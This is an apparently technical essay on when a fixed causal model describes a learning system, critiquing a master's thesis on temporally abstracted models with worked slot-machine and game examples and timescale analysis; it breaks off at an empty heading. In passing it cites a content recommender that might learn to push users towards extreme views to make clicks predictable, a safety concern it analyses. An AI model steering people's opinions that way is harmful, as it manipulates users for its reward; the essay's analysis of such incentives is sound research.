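# When a fixed causal model of a learning system is useful: how slowly agents and environments must change

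## What does it mean to describe a learning system by a fixed causal model?

A learning system contains at least one part whose behaviour changes with experience, such as an animal, a firm, or a program in training. We can describe the learning step by step, or we can use a fixed causal model, which is a single diagram of how the system behaves once the learning has settled. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to do, because the diagrams are short and show the learner's goal explicitly. Using one assumes that the learner, and the world it learns about, stay the same for long enough that the learning can be called settled.

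A program plays two slot machines, one play at a time. Machine A pays out a coin on 60% of plays and machine B on 40%, but the program is not given these rates. It stores one number, its chance of choosing A, which starts at 50%. If the machine it has just played paid out, the program shifts the number one percentage point towards that machine. If not, it shifts the number one point away. The number stays between 0% and 100%. Whichever machine the program picks, the number moves towards A with probability 0.6 and away from A with probability 0.4, so it rises by 0.2 points per play on average and needs about 250 plays to reach 100%.

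### The same learner, drawn twice

A causal model is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, plus a rule for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. For one play of the slot machines, the graph is choice → payout, and the probability of any choice and payout together is P(choice) × P(payout | choice).

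An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. To calculate the effect of do(choice = A), which sets the choice to A, we replace the rule for the choice with A and leave every other rule unchanged. Seeing the program pick A a thousand times in a row is evidence that A gives more reward, but if we intervene to force those picks, the picks themselves tell us nothing.

The choice and the payout are object-level variables because they take a new value at every play. Each has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that generates its value. The mechanism for the payout is the pair of odds, 60% and 40%, and the mechanism for the choice is the program's number. The mechanism behind an agent's actions is usually called its policy.

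Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, draws a slot-machine learner of this kind in both ways. The step-by-step drawing has a copy of all four variables (policy, choice, odds and payout) for each play. The policy affects the choice, the choice and the odds affect the payout, and the policy, choice and payout together produce the policy for the next play. A model with this structure is a dynamic Bayesian network. It has one graph for the starting state and one set of rules that the modeller reuses to get from each step to the next.

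The fixed drawing has only four variables, and it includes an arrow that the step-by-step drawing lacks, running directly from the payoff rule to the policy. In the step-by-step drawing, the odds affect the policy only through hundreds of choices and payouts. The fixed drawing replaces all of these with a single arrow, which means that different odds would have produced a different policy. Ånestrand compares the two drawings to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's physical stance, which describes a system by its physical workings, and intentional stance, which describes it by its beliefs and desires.

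Once the program's number has climbed, it keeps changing, but the fraction of plays it spends at each value settles. It is at exactly 100% for a third of the plays, at 99% for two ninths, at 98% for four twenty-sevenths and so on down, with an average of 98%. These fractions form a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over a system's states that stays the same from one step to the next. In symbols, π is stationary if π(x′) = Σₓ π(x) P(x′ | x) for every state x′.

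### Changes the learner can and cannot adapt to

If someone swaps the two machines' odds, what the settled program then earns per play depends on whether it has time to relearn. If the swap lasts for one play and the program has no information about it, the program almost certainly picks A and earns about 0.4 coins on average. If the swap is permanent and the program has time to relearn, it ends up on B and earns about 0.6, as before.

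*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the two cases. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents settle their policies, so they can adapt to it. In the graph, it changes a mechanism variable, and to calculate its effect one changes the game and then solves it. A post-policy intervention happens after the policies are settled, and the agents do not adapt. It changes an object-level variable, and one applies that change after solving the original game.

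When there is more than one agent, the gap can turn a gain into a loss. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system is given only the worker's education. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

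Suppose the worker and the firm have settled on policies that are best responses to each other, and the worker is then forced to attend university without the firm's knowledge. The worker's expected payoff is 7/2 if the firm had settled on hiring graduates and −3/2 if it had settled on rejecting them. (Rejecting graduates can be a best response because it doesn't lower the firm's payoff while no worker goes to university.) If instead a lottery that the firm knows about sends workers to university with probability one half, a degree no longer carries any information about temperament. The firm then does best by hiring everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4.

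Those figures are not quite comparable, because the lottery also sends fewer people to university. A cleaner comparison keeps the change the same and varies only what the firm knows. When the firm knows that every worker must attend, it hires them all and the worker's expected payoff is 7/2, so the firm's knowledge is enough to remove the −3/2.

Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what the agents know when they decide, not in the order of play. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions, such as when the worker has heard of the lottery and the firm has not.

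An agent that learns by trial and error, though, needs time to find things out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of intervention in a repeated game. A mechanism intervention applies at every time step, so the agent can learn about it, while an object-level intervention applies to a single episode after learning has converged.

A fixed causal model describes a learning system right after a change, before it has adapted at all, and once it has fully adapted. In many real cases, the system has only partly adapted. If the slot machines' odds swap permanently, then about 240 plays later the program is choosing between the machines at random and earning 0.5 coins a play. This matches neither what it earns right after the swap nor what it earns once it has fully adapted, so a fixed causal model doesn't cover it. Whether anyone needs to describe the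 period in between depends on how long it lasts compared with everything else that is going on.

### The claim that things change slowly enough

Ånestrand's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology aims to formalise the step from the first drawing to the second. He calls the result a temporally abstracted model (TAM), a fixed causal model of a learning system after learning has converged. His definition requires the policy to stay exactly constant, because he considers allowing limited variation but finds any such limit arbitrary.

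The slot-machine program above doesn't meet this condition, because its number keeps moving between 100% and the middle nineties. The learner in Ånestrand's main example follows much the same update rule, except that each number stops changing for good once it reaches 0 or 1, which makes the convergence exact. But that learner could never respond to a later change, which is awkward because Ånestrand holds elsewhere in the thesis that an agent should start adapting again if its environment changes.

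So almost none of the learners anyone would want to apply the definition to fit it. Ånestrand addresses this in one sentence of his discussion chapter, where he writes that in practice "agents and the environment changes slowly enough" for a description by a TAM to be useful.

He gives no number, citation or experiment to support the sentence. The systems he works through are algorithms on paper: the example just mentioned, a slot-machine learner, and a standard reinforcement-learning method in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them. He concedes that the updates in this last method never really stop, and proposes to count it as converged once its policy and value estimates have not changed significantly for a long time. He doesn't specify how long that is or how much change is significant. He says the thesis has no method for determining whether a policy converges,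 and lists this and applications to real systems as future work.

He is also less sure of the point a page later. He suggests that humans manage to adapt to one another because their surroundings change slowly enough for meaningful predictions. Yet they never reach an equilibrium, and he says a TAM "might" still give qualitative insight in that case. A person's memory keeps accumulating, so it has no stationary distribution, even if the way the person uses it hardly changes.

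None of this seriously undermines a thesis about definitions. But the sentence is an empirical claim, and the usefulness of the whole construction outside idealised cases depends on its being true.

### Three tests of usefulness

"Useful" can mean at least three things here, and they come apart.

The forecast test checks whether the fixed model predicts what an observer will see over a stated period. The result can depend on the period chosen. With constant odds, the fixed model of the slot-machine program predicts 0.6 coins per play. Once the program has settled, it earns 0.596, a negligible difference, but over its first 250 plays it earns only about 0.55.

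The intervention test checks whether the model predicts what happens when someone changes part of the system. To be fair, the test must specify whether the learner can adapt to the change and how long after the change to measure the result. Otherwise, a defender of the model can always pick the result with adaptation or the result without it, whichever fits the model.

The graph test ignores the model's numbers and checks only whether its arrows correctly show who adapts to what. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment that settles this by varying one variable and seeing whether a second responds while all the others are held fixed.

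Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1 and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it starts going left, so the causal model has an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's policy. An experimenter who lowered the probability only to 0.8 could miss that arrow, because going right would still be best and a mouse already playing its best policy wouldn't change its behavior. An experimenter who measured the policy before the mouse had finished learning could miss it too. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy by watching many games after learning has converged, and note that full precision would take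 infinitely many.

Getting the arrows right matters because people draw conclusions about safety from them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that might learn to push people towards extreme views, since extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. They concluded from their diagram that the recommender would then have no incentive to steer opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model comes from. If designers fit it to past click data, a change in how people react to content changes the user model and, through it, the recommender's policy, a path missing from the original diagram.

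A model can pass the graph test but fail the forecast test. If the slot machines swap odds every 100 plays, the program moves about 20 points towards the better machine before the next swap reverses its direction, so over a long run it picks the better machine little more than half the time. A forecast from the fixed model that it will nearly always pick the better machine would therefore be badly wrong. Yet the arrow from payoff rule to policy is correct, because the program adapts to the odds at every play, even though it never catches up with them.

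The arrow also doesn't show how quickly the agent adapts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group (researchers who model agents with causal graphs), give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If the grass is replaced with a type that needs less water, he will water less. The graph is the same whether he takes a week or three summers to notice. They suggest measuring the speed of adaptation with mechanism interventions at different timescales, but present this as an extension the framework still needs.

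A fixed model can also fail because the system stops learning. Suppose the slot-machine program's updates are stopped after a thousand plays and it is then put to use. As long as the odds hold, the fixed model forecasts its earnings almost perfectly. If the odds are permanently swapped, the model predicts that earnings will return to 0.6 coins, but they never do, because the program can no longer learn. The arrow is now wrong too, at least for the program on its own. Kenton and colleagues would say that the training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, while the frozen policy in general is not. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adapt if its heater were turned into a cooler, though designers who had known of the change would have built it differently. Who adapts to what therefore depends on whether the model includes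 the people who retrain or redesign the system, and on whether they act within the period in question.

Ånestrand does not say which kind of usefulness he means. The context suggests the graph test, since he argues that the causal structure can be useful even when nobody knows or can compute the stationary distribution. But he also hopes to predict how agents in a stable system will behave by looking for game-theoretic equilibria, and that requires the model's forecasts to be correct as well as its arrows.

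## How is a learning process turned into a fixed causal model?

Kenton and colleagues base their fixed models on a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

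The definition refers to changes that may never happen so that it excludes the rock. Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if assuming that it pursues some goal makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent because the rock blocks water as well as something designed to do so.

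The definition also implies that the frozen slot-machine program counts as an agent only together with its training. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. If the arrow from environment to policy comes from the training process, the relevant speed of adaptation is the speed of retraining, regardless of how fast the trained program acts.

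Kenton and colleagues test for agency on a graph by examining the arrows between mechanisms. Suppose V might be a decision and W its goal. The policy for V must still respond to a change in the rule for W when W no longer affects any other variable, which indicates that W matters for its own sake. The response must also disappear when V no longer affects anything, which indicates that the policy was responding for the sake of V's effects. The mouse's policy responds to the cheese in this way. It responds to the slipperiness of the ice only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is a means and cheese is the goal.

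Their proof that the test works assumes that agents always play best responses and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Simple learners can break the second assumption. If both slot machines pay out on 60% of plays, the program from the introduction drifts towards whichever machine gets ahead first. If both pay out on 40%, it hovers around an even split. Its policy changes with the payout rate even though its choice has no effect, so it fails the second half of the test. It still adapts when the odds swap, so it meets the informal definition.

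### Folding many rounds into one

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues show where the arrow from payoff rule to policy comes from. They graph two rounds of a slot-machine game, in which the policy for the second round depends on the choice and payout in the first. Then they remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph by averaging over their possible values. The payoff rule influences the second policy through the first payout, so removing that payout leaves a direct arrow from the payoff rule to the second policy.

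The last step merges the two copies of the policy into one variable and the two copies of the payoff rule into another. Observing the merged policy means observing its second-round copy, while setting it means setting both copies.

Two rounds are enough to produce the arrow, but a single play moves the slot-machine program's number by only one percentage point. The graph therefore has to merge hundreds of rounds for the merged policy to be one that the program has learned. Accordingly, Kenton and colleagues measure mechanisms after learning has converged. Merging the copies of the payoff rule also assumes that the rule was the same in every round. That is a mild assumption over two rounds, but over the 250 or so that the program needs, it means that the environment must not change while the program learns.

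This is one example, and a general theory of removing variables from such graphs is left for later work. In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, the forum writer johnswentworth (2020) had already asked for a similar theory, covering which models without agents can be abstracted into models with agents and which questions still get the right answer afterwards. The post gives a partial example in which several instruments measure the same hidden quantity with little error, and a detector lights up if one reading is far from the rest. The detector never lights up unless someone sets one of the readings by hand, in which case it usually does. It therefore behaves as if it were inspecting the causal model and reporting a missing arrow, although it is built from ordinary parts. It isn't an agent, however, because it doesn't act on anything.

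### Building a temporally abstracted model

Ånestrand starts with the learning process itself. In the models of Hammond and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, object-level variables never affect mechanisms. But a learner's choices and rewards do affect its policy, so Ånestrand adds arrows for these effects, called update edges.

An update edge is allowed only where a variable affects the mechanism at every later step. If the influence lasts for one step, an ordinary arrow to the next action represents it. For example, an ordinary arrow can represent a driver's reaction to a red light. An update edge is appropriate when a driver skids on ice and brakes earlier on ice from then on, because the skid has changed the driver's policy.

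Any mechanism without update edges has to stay constant for the whole process, which rules out drift in the environment. A modeller who wants the slot machines' odds to change can make the odds an object-level variable, with a fixed rule for how they move. The odds then need a stationary distribution of their own, which they have if they swap at random but not if they rise steadily.

To turn the learning process into a TAM, we choose a step T late enough for the learning to have converged and discard everything before it. Each mechanism that had update edges becomes a dynamic mechanism, which holds whatever the learner has learned. The environment's rules stay the same. Because the earlier steps are gone, the variables at step T also need starting distributions, which we supply with prior mechanisms.

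Each dynamic and prior mechanism has a stationarity relation, which lists the values it may take given the other mechanisms that affect it. In the games of Hammond and colleagues, rationality relations do this job, for instance by stating that each player's policy is a best response to the others. A game simply assumes its rationality relations, while a TAM is supposed to derive its stationarity relations from the learning process. They have to meet three requirements:

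1. The permitted mechanisms must produce a stationary distribution over the object-level variables at step T.
2. A dynamic mechanism's value must never change after step T.
3. The dependencies between object-level variables must be the same at every step, apart from those that run through one added hidden variable, E.

The first two say that the world and the learner have both settled. The third is harder to see the point of without numbers.

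### The thesis's example, with numbers

Ånestrand's main example has three variables, each 0 or 1. A is the situation, B is the learner's choice after seeing A, and C is the reward. Two parameters, p and r, describe the environment. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the rules are as follows.

- A copies the learner's previous choice with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- When A = 0, C equals 0 with probability 0.5, equals B with probability 0.4 and equals the opposite of B with probability 0.1.
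- When A = 1, C repeats its own previous value with probability 0.5, equals the opposite of B with probability 0.4 and equals B with probability 0.1.

The learner does best at each step by choosing B = 1 when A = 0, and B = 0 when A = 1. Its policy consists of two numbers, q0 and q1, its probabilities of choosing B = 1 when A = 0 and when A = 1. Both start at 0.5. After each step, the learner raises the probability of the choice it just made by a step size α if C was 1, and lowers it by α if C was 0. It updates only the probability for that step's value of A, and a probability that reaches 0 or 1 never changes again. Ånestrand sets α to 0.05 and assumes that the learner ends up with the best policy, q0 = 1 and q1 = 0.

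With that policy, A keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and in the long run it equals 1 on half of the steps. When A = 0, C is 1 with probability 0.4. When A = 1, the reward partly depends on the previous reward. The thesis's formula is P(C = 1 | A = 1) = r + r/(1 + p), or about 0.764.

If someone sets A to 1 for a single step, the probability is lower. The formula for P(C = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 1.5r + r/(4(1 + p)), which gives about 0.691. The gap comes from the previous reward. Seeing A = 1 is evidence that A was also 1 one step earlier, when rewards were good, so the previous C was 1 with probability 0.727. Setting A to 1 tells us nothing about the step before, and the previous C was then 1 with probability only 0.582. C repeats its previous value half the time, so half of this difference carries over. (When A = 0, C ignores its previous value, and observing and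 intervening both give 0.4.)

A fixed model that starts at step T has no previous step to carry this information. With only the arrows among A, B and C, it would have to give the same answer for seeing A = 1 and for setting it. Ånestrand therefore adds E as a hidden common cause of A and C. E is 0 or 1 with equal probability, A simply equals E unless someone intervenes, and C depends on E as well as on A and B. If E is 1, setting A to 1 changes nothing and C is 1 with probability 0.764. If E is 0, A would have been 0, the previous reward was probably poor, and setting A to 1 gives 0.618. The average of the two is 0.691, as it should be. E stands for nothing in the original system beyond the history that the model has thrown away. (Settled data can mislead about causes in other ways too, which E does not repair.)

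### Questions before and after the system settles

Changing A for one step after everything has settled is a post-stationary intervention. A pre-stationary intervention changes a mechanism, and the system then settles under the new rule. These correspond to the post-policy and pre-policy interventions of the game models, except that after a pre-stationary intervention the environment's distributions have to settle again as well as the policies. For example, if A is made 1 at every step, good rewards make further good rewards more likely, and C is 1 with probability 0.8. The reward rate is therefore 0.764 when we observe A = 1, 0.691 when we impose it once and 0.8 when we impose it permanently.

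In a TAM, changing one of the environment's rules means changing it at every step of the original process, including the steps during which the learner was learning. If r is 0.1 instead of 0.4 throughout, the TAM predicts that the learner will learn the opposite policy and get C = 1 with probability 0.4 when A = 0. But if r falls to 0.1 after the learner has reached q0 = 1, the learner is stuck with its policy and gets C = 1 with probability only 0.1 when A = 0. To get 0.1 from a TAM, we have to fix the policy by hand as well as change r. As with the frozen slot-machine program, the arrow from the reward rule to the policy describes only what happens when the learning process is rerun under the new rule.

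Interventions on the prior mechanisms are more restricted. These mechanisms summarise where the system has settled, so an intervention can set one only to a value that its stationarity relation already permits. Ånestrand calls this a logical dependence and concludes that a TAM is a logical object, which doesn't represent anything in the physical universe. This fits poorly with the modelling advice of Kenton and colleagues, who want variables to be logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. An experimenter can change r but can't directly change the system's long-run distribution.

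A TAM's answer to a question can also be a set of probabilities. If p = 0, A is always the opposite of the learner's last choice. If q0 reaches 1 first, A stays at 0 forever and C is 1 with probability 0.4. If q1 reaches 0 first, A stays at 1 forever and that probability is 0.8. The model includes both outcomes but not their likelihoods, which Ånestrand suggests adding as an extension.

### Does the learner get there?

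The analysis above relies on the learner reaching q0 = 1. Ånestrand mentions a small chance that the learner settles on a worse policy, but ignores it for simplicity. This is fair for q0, because at α = 0.05 and r = 0.4 its chance of reaching 0 before 1 is about 2 in 100,000. A bigger problem, which Ånestrand doesn't discuss, is that the learning rule doesn't pull q0 towards 1.

When A = 0, the learner raises q0 if C matches B and lowers it if they differ. If B = 1, they match with probability r. If B = 0, they match with probability 0.5 + r. The overall probability of a match is q0 × r + (1 − q0) × (0.5 + r), and the average update is α times the probability of a match minus that of a mismatch. This simplifies to

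average update = α(2r − q0).

So q0 rises while it is below 2r and falls while it is above. With r = 0.4 it comes to rest around 0.8. The reason is that even the better choice fails on 60% of the occasions when A = 0, and the learner marks that choice down each time. The more often it makes the right choice, the more often it gets discouraged from making it. (The other number, q1, has no such trouble. Its average update is negative all the way down to 0.)

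The learner's q0 gets from 0.8 to 1 only through a lucky run of updates, which becomes less likely as the step size α shrinks. Random updates scatter q0 around 0.8 with a standard deviation of roughly √(α/2). At α = 0.05 this is 0.16, and q0 reaches 1 after about 90 updates on average. At α = 0.01 it takes several thousand. At α = 0.001 the standard deviation is 0.022, so 1 is almost nine standard deviations away. The waiting time grows roughly as exp(0.04/α), and at this step size it is on the order of 10²⁰ updates, or about 3,000 years at a billion updates per second.

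A learner with α = 0.001 will therefore keep q0 near 0.8 and q1 at 0 over any realistic period. Its long-run behaviour is steady but differs from what the TAM describes.

| | TAM outcome (q0 = 1, q1 = 0) | Slow learner (q0 ≈ 0.8, q1 = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| P(A = 1) | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| P(C = 1 given A = 0) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| P(C = 1 given A = 1) | 0.764 | 0.745 |
| P(C = 1 given do(A = 1)) | 0.691 | 0.716 |
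| P(C = 1) overall | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The probabilities for C given A are fairly close, but the frequency of A = 1 is far off, because the slow learner's mistakes when A = 0 tend to make A = 1 at the next step. Rewards are better when A = 1, so the slow learner earns more overall than the supposedly optimal one. This is possible because the policy in the TAM is optimal only for the current step's reward.

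The step size can also determine which of several outcomes occurs. When p = 0, a learner with α = 0.001 almost certainly reaches q1 = 0 long before q0 = 1, so it ends up with the reward rate of 0.8. This cannot be predicted from the TAM, because both outcomes satisfy its stationarity relations.

The slow learner does well on the graph test. Its policy depends on r, as the arrow in the TAM indicates, and if r later falls from 0.4 to 0.3, q0 moves from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The fast learner satisfies the definition, but its policy does not respond to the change because it has stopped learning. The slow learner therefore fits Kenton and colleagues' standard for an agent better than the fast learner does, even though it never converges.

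### Why demand exact convergence?

Besides the difficulty of choosing a tolerance, Ånestrand gives two reasons for the strict requirement. First, a TAM should describe agents that have adapted to their environment, and a policy that is still changing has not finished adapting. Second, a policy that changes a lot is hard to interpret, because we can't easily tell whether the changes serve a goal. Ånestrand argues that a person who frequently and drastically changes their mind isn't optimising for anything over time, and is better modelled as part of the environment.

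These are good reasons to exclude wildly unstable policies, but weak reasons to exclude a policy that wobbles around a fixed point. Ånestrand agrees that the abstraction should still work for such a policy. The discussion chapter considers update edges that keep having a small effect. In that case, the system "could reach" an almost stationary distribution, and the model would remain useful.

The learner with α = 0.001 is such a case. Each update changes its policy by a thousandth, and the system reaches an almost stationary distribution. However, A = 1 for 72% of the time in that distribution, compared with 50% in the TAM's. Small updates make a system nearly stationary without bringing it near any of the outcomes in which updating has stopped, and here they keep it away from those outcomes.

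A natural fix is to replace the second requirement, that the policy never changes, with a weaker one. We could require only that the average update is zero, or that any remaining average update would push the policy past a limit such as q1 = 0. That would select q0 = 0.8 and give the right-hand column of the table. We would also need to show that the policy stays close to such a point, which depends on how fast the learner and its surroundings change.

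Ånestrand instead suggests treating a policy that doesn't converge as an object-level variable governed by a fixed rule. This doesn't help with the slow learner unless we also delete the stopping rule. Because q0 stops permanently when it reaches 0 or 1, every exactly stationary distribution still puts it at one of those values, however many thousands of years it takes to get there.

For the slot-machine problem, Ånestrand's thesis suggests designing the policy to converge. The policy could include a measure of how certain the learner is that it has found the best machine, which would fall whenever a reward contradicted the learner's expectation. Ånestrand says this would make the optimal policy the only stable state, but with random payouts that policy probably wouldn't be stable either. If the best machine pays out 60% of the time, the other 40% of plays would contradict the learner's expectation,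 so the measure would keep changing unless the learner eventually stopped updating it.

Ånestrand proposes using existing convergence proofs to supply the missing method of establishing convergence. The example suggests that this gap matters. Its stationarity relation requires the policy to maximise expected reward, "for simplicity", so the learning rule plays no part in determining what the learner has learned. The example therefore assumes the step from learning process to fixed model that the TAM was meant to formalise.

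### What counts as a mechanism?

The modeller must first decide which changing quantities are mechanisms and which are object-level variables. Ånestrand acknowledges that this choice is often unclear. Drawing a variable as a mechanism with update edges means treating it as the policy of a possible learning agent.

Whether the slot-machine program settles, and whether it contains an agent, both depend on what we call its policy. So far we have treated its number as the policy, which makes the program an agent that never quite converges. We could equally call the number its memory, in which case its policy is the rule "choose A with the probability stored in memory". That policy never changes, and the memory has the exact stationary distribution worked out in the introduction, so the program now meets all the requirements of a TAM, which it didn't before. But there is no longer an arrow from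 the odds to the policy. The odds affect only the long-run distribution of the memory, and Ånestrand says that mechanisms of that sort shouldn't count as decision rules. By that standard, the program described this way contains no agent.

With two learners, the choice of which variables to treat as mechanisms can change the number of agents. The two policies may never both converge, even though the first can converge while the second keeps changing. If we then draw the second learner's policy as an object-level variable, the first learner is an agent and the second is part of its environment. Ånestrand concludes that finding every possible agent requires trying every way of dividing the system into mechanisms and object-level variables.

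Kenton and colleagues find that the labels also depend on which variables the graph includes. For example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and it reads correctly or it doesn't. With all three variables in the graph, their method labels the blueprint as the decision and the correct reading as the goal. If the graph omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits the reading instead, the goal is to produce a particular kind of thermometer. They consider all three answers reasonable, as descriptions of one process within different frames.

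The frame can matter a great deal for safety analysis. In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action and another (the actor) chooses actions based on those predictions. When Kenton and colleagues draw both components, they find two agents, since the actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one. Under the usual single-agent test, neither agent in this graph has an incentive to influence the state of the world. When they draw only the action, the state and the reward, they find one agent that does have this incentive, which matches how such systems behave. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that the simpler graph is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, in which the remaining agent's goal is the reward itself. This abstraction removes a component of the system, whereas a TAM removes its history. Ånestrand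 notes that the two abstractions interact in this algorithm, because the reward comes to influence the combined agent's policy only through training.

People are the hardest case. If a person's ever-growing memory is an object-level variable and the way the person uses it is the policy, the first requirement fails. Ånestrand therefore suggests a version of the theory in which only the policy has to converge. That version would cover people, but almost anything a learner picks up can be described as memory, and the more of it we describe that way, the more slowly the policy changes. So we can't say whether an agent changes slowly enough until we specify which of its changing parts are its policy.

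## How slow is slow enough?

Ånestrand writes that the speed of behaviour change is "crucial" for something to count as an agent. But a speed is only fast or slow compared with another speed, and the thesis doesn't specify which one. Once we have decided which part of a system is its policy, we have four lengths of time to compare.

The state's relaxation time is how long the object-level variables take to return most of the way to their long-run pattern after a disturbance, with the policy held fixed. The learning time is how long the policy takes to adapt when the environment's rules change. The drift time is how long those rules take to change substantially. The period of use is how long someone relies on the model's answers.

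For the slot-machine program, the relaxation time is a single play, because no payout depends on the one before. The learning time is about 250 plays if the program starts with an even split between the machines, and nearly 500 if it starts with a strong preference for the worse one. If the machines permanently swap odds after the program has settled on A, a model with a constant policy predicts about 0.40 coins per play, and a model with a re-learned policy predicts about 0.60. The program averages about 0.41 over the next 10 plays, close to the constant-policy prediction, and about 0.59 over the next 5,000, close to the re-learned one. Over the next 500 plays it averages about 0.50, so both models are off by 0.1.

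A model with a constant policy therefore needs a period of use much shorter than the learning time. A model with a re-learned policy needs the four times in this order, where ≪ means "much shorter than":

state relaxation ≪ learning ≪ use ≪ drift

If the state settles much faster than the policy changes, the learner responds to the long-run averages that a fixed model contains. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2013), in *Unstable Dynamics of Adaptation in Unknown Environment due to Novelty Seeking*, make a similar point about a learner that sees only the rewards of the options it picks. If such a learner adapts much more slowly than it interacts with its environment, it can sample every option before its choice probabilities change, so it effectively knows all the rewards.

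Learning must take much less time than the period of use, so that the adjustment takes up only a small part of that period. The period of use must also be much shorter than the time the odds take to drift, because otherwise the model describes odds that no longer hold. A user who keeps measuring the odds and updating the model can drop this second condition and needs only learning to be much faster than drift.

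As a rule of thumb, the ratio of each time to the next longer one adds an error of about its own size. To keep each error near 10%, the drift time must be 1,000 times the relaxation time, and to keep each near 1%, it must be a million times. If a shop's sales settle within a day, it meets the 10% standard when the owner learns in ten days, the model stays in use for 100 days and customers' tastes last about three years. At 1%, the model would have to stay in use for 27 years and the tastes would have to last 2,700 years.

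A fixed model needs the environment's properties to change slowly, but the environment's state can change quickly. The weather, for example, can change every hour while the climate stays the same. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, by Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), describes organisms as slow-changing variables that learn about fast-changing ones in their environment. These fast-changing variables describe the environment's state. Vanchurin and colleagues also say, roughly, that a system cannot survive if the environment's properties change faster than it can learn them.

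Natural selection is a reason to expect living learners to keep up with drift, since those that couldn't keep up died out. But survival requires only a minimal accuracy, so learners that are usually somewhat out of date could easily survive. Vanchurin and colleagues also present the selection argument as part of a general theory of evolution, and they don't measure how fast any organism learns.

### How far does a learner lag behind?

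Take a learner whose policy is a single number x, and let θ be the value of x that would be best in the present environment. The learner closes a fraction α of the gap per step:

x′ = α(θ − x)

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes. (The slow learner in the previous section follows this equation on average, with 2r as its target.) If θ stays still, the gap shrinks to about 37% of its size every 1/α steps, so 1/α is the learning time.

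Now let θ rise at a constant rate v. The gap L = θ − x grows by v per step because the target moves, and shrinks by αL because the learner follows it:

L′ = v − αL

The lag L stops changing when it reaches v/α. If the full range of θ is 1, the drift time is 1/v, so the lag is the learning time divided by the drift time. A learning time of 1,000 steps and a drift time of 100,000 steps give a lag of 1% of the range. With a drift time of 3,000 steps, the lag is 33%.

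The lag stays at v/α, the distance the target moves in 1/α steps, so the learner's policy is always the one that was best 1/α steps earlier. Even at 33%, a fixed model could therefore forecast the policy well if its user gave it the environment from 1,000 steps earlier.

Real learners rarely observe their target directly. A program that estimates a machine's payout rate sees only a coin or no coin, which amounts to the rate plus noise. Let σ² be the variance of this noise, and let the payout rate wander at random in steps with standard deviation d. After each play, the program moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest payout. Its new error is (1 − α) times the old error, plus α times the noise, minus the latest step of the payout rate. These parts are independent, so their variances add up, and the long-run mean squared error M satisfies

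M = (1 − α)²M + α²σ² + d²

For small α, this gives

M ≈ ασ²/2 + d²/(2α)

Raising α makes the learner respond more to noise, while lowering it makes the learner slower to follow changes in the payout rate. M is smallest when α = d/σ, which gives M = dσ. For example, if σ is 0.5 and d is 0.001, the best learning time (1/α) is 500 plays and the typical error (√M) is 0.022, which is also about how far the payout rate drifts in 500 plays.

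In a wandering environment, the best learner of this kind never stops updating. A learner that gives equal weight to everything it has seen has a step size of 1/n after n observations. This makes its policy converge if the environment is constant, which is what Ånestrand's definition requires. But if the target drifts at a steady rate v, the learner lags behind it by about vn/2, and the lag grows with n.

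Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a more general bound for a learner that moves downhill on a bowl-shaped loss function while the lowest point shifts. The bound has a term for the starting error, which dies away, a noise term proportional to the step size α, and a drift term proportional to (Δ/α)², where Δ limits how far the lowest point typically moves per step. Because the lowest point may keep moving in one direction, the best step size is proportional to the cube root of Δ²/σ², where σ² is the noise variance. For a random walk, whose steps partly cancel out, the best step size is proportional to Δ/σ.

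We can use this to revisit the two cases of steady drift, now with payout noise of variance 0.25 and a learner that uses the best step size. With a drift time of 100,000 steps, the best learning time is about 850 steps and the typical error is 1.5%. With a drift time of 3,000 steps, the best learning time is about 80 steps and the typical error is 5%, far below the earlier 33%, so a learner that can adjust its own speed copes with much faster drift. But slowing the drift 33-fold reduces the error only about threefold. With noise, the error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, so the environment must change 1,000 times more slowly to make the error ten times smaller.

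### How far does the state lag behind?

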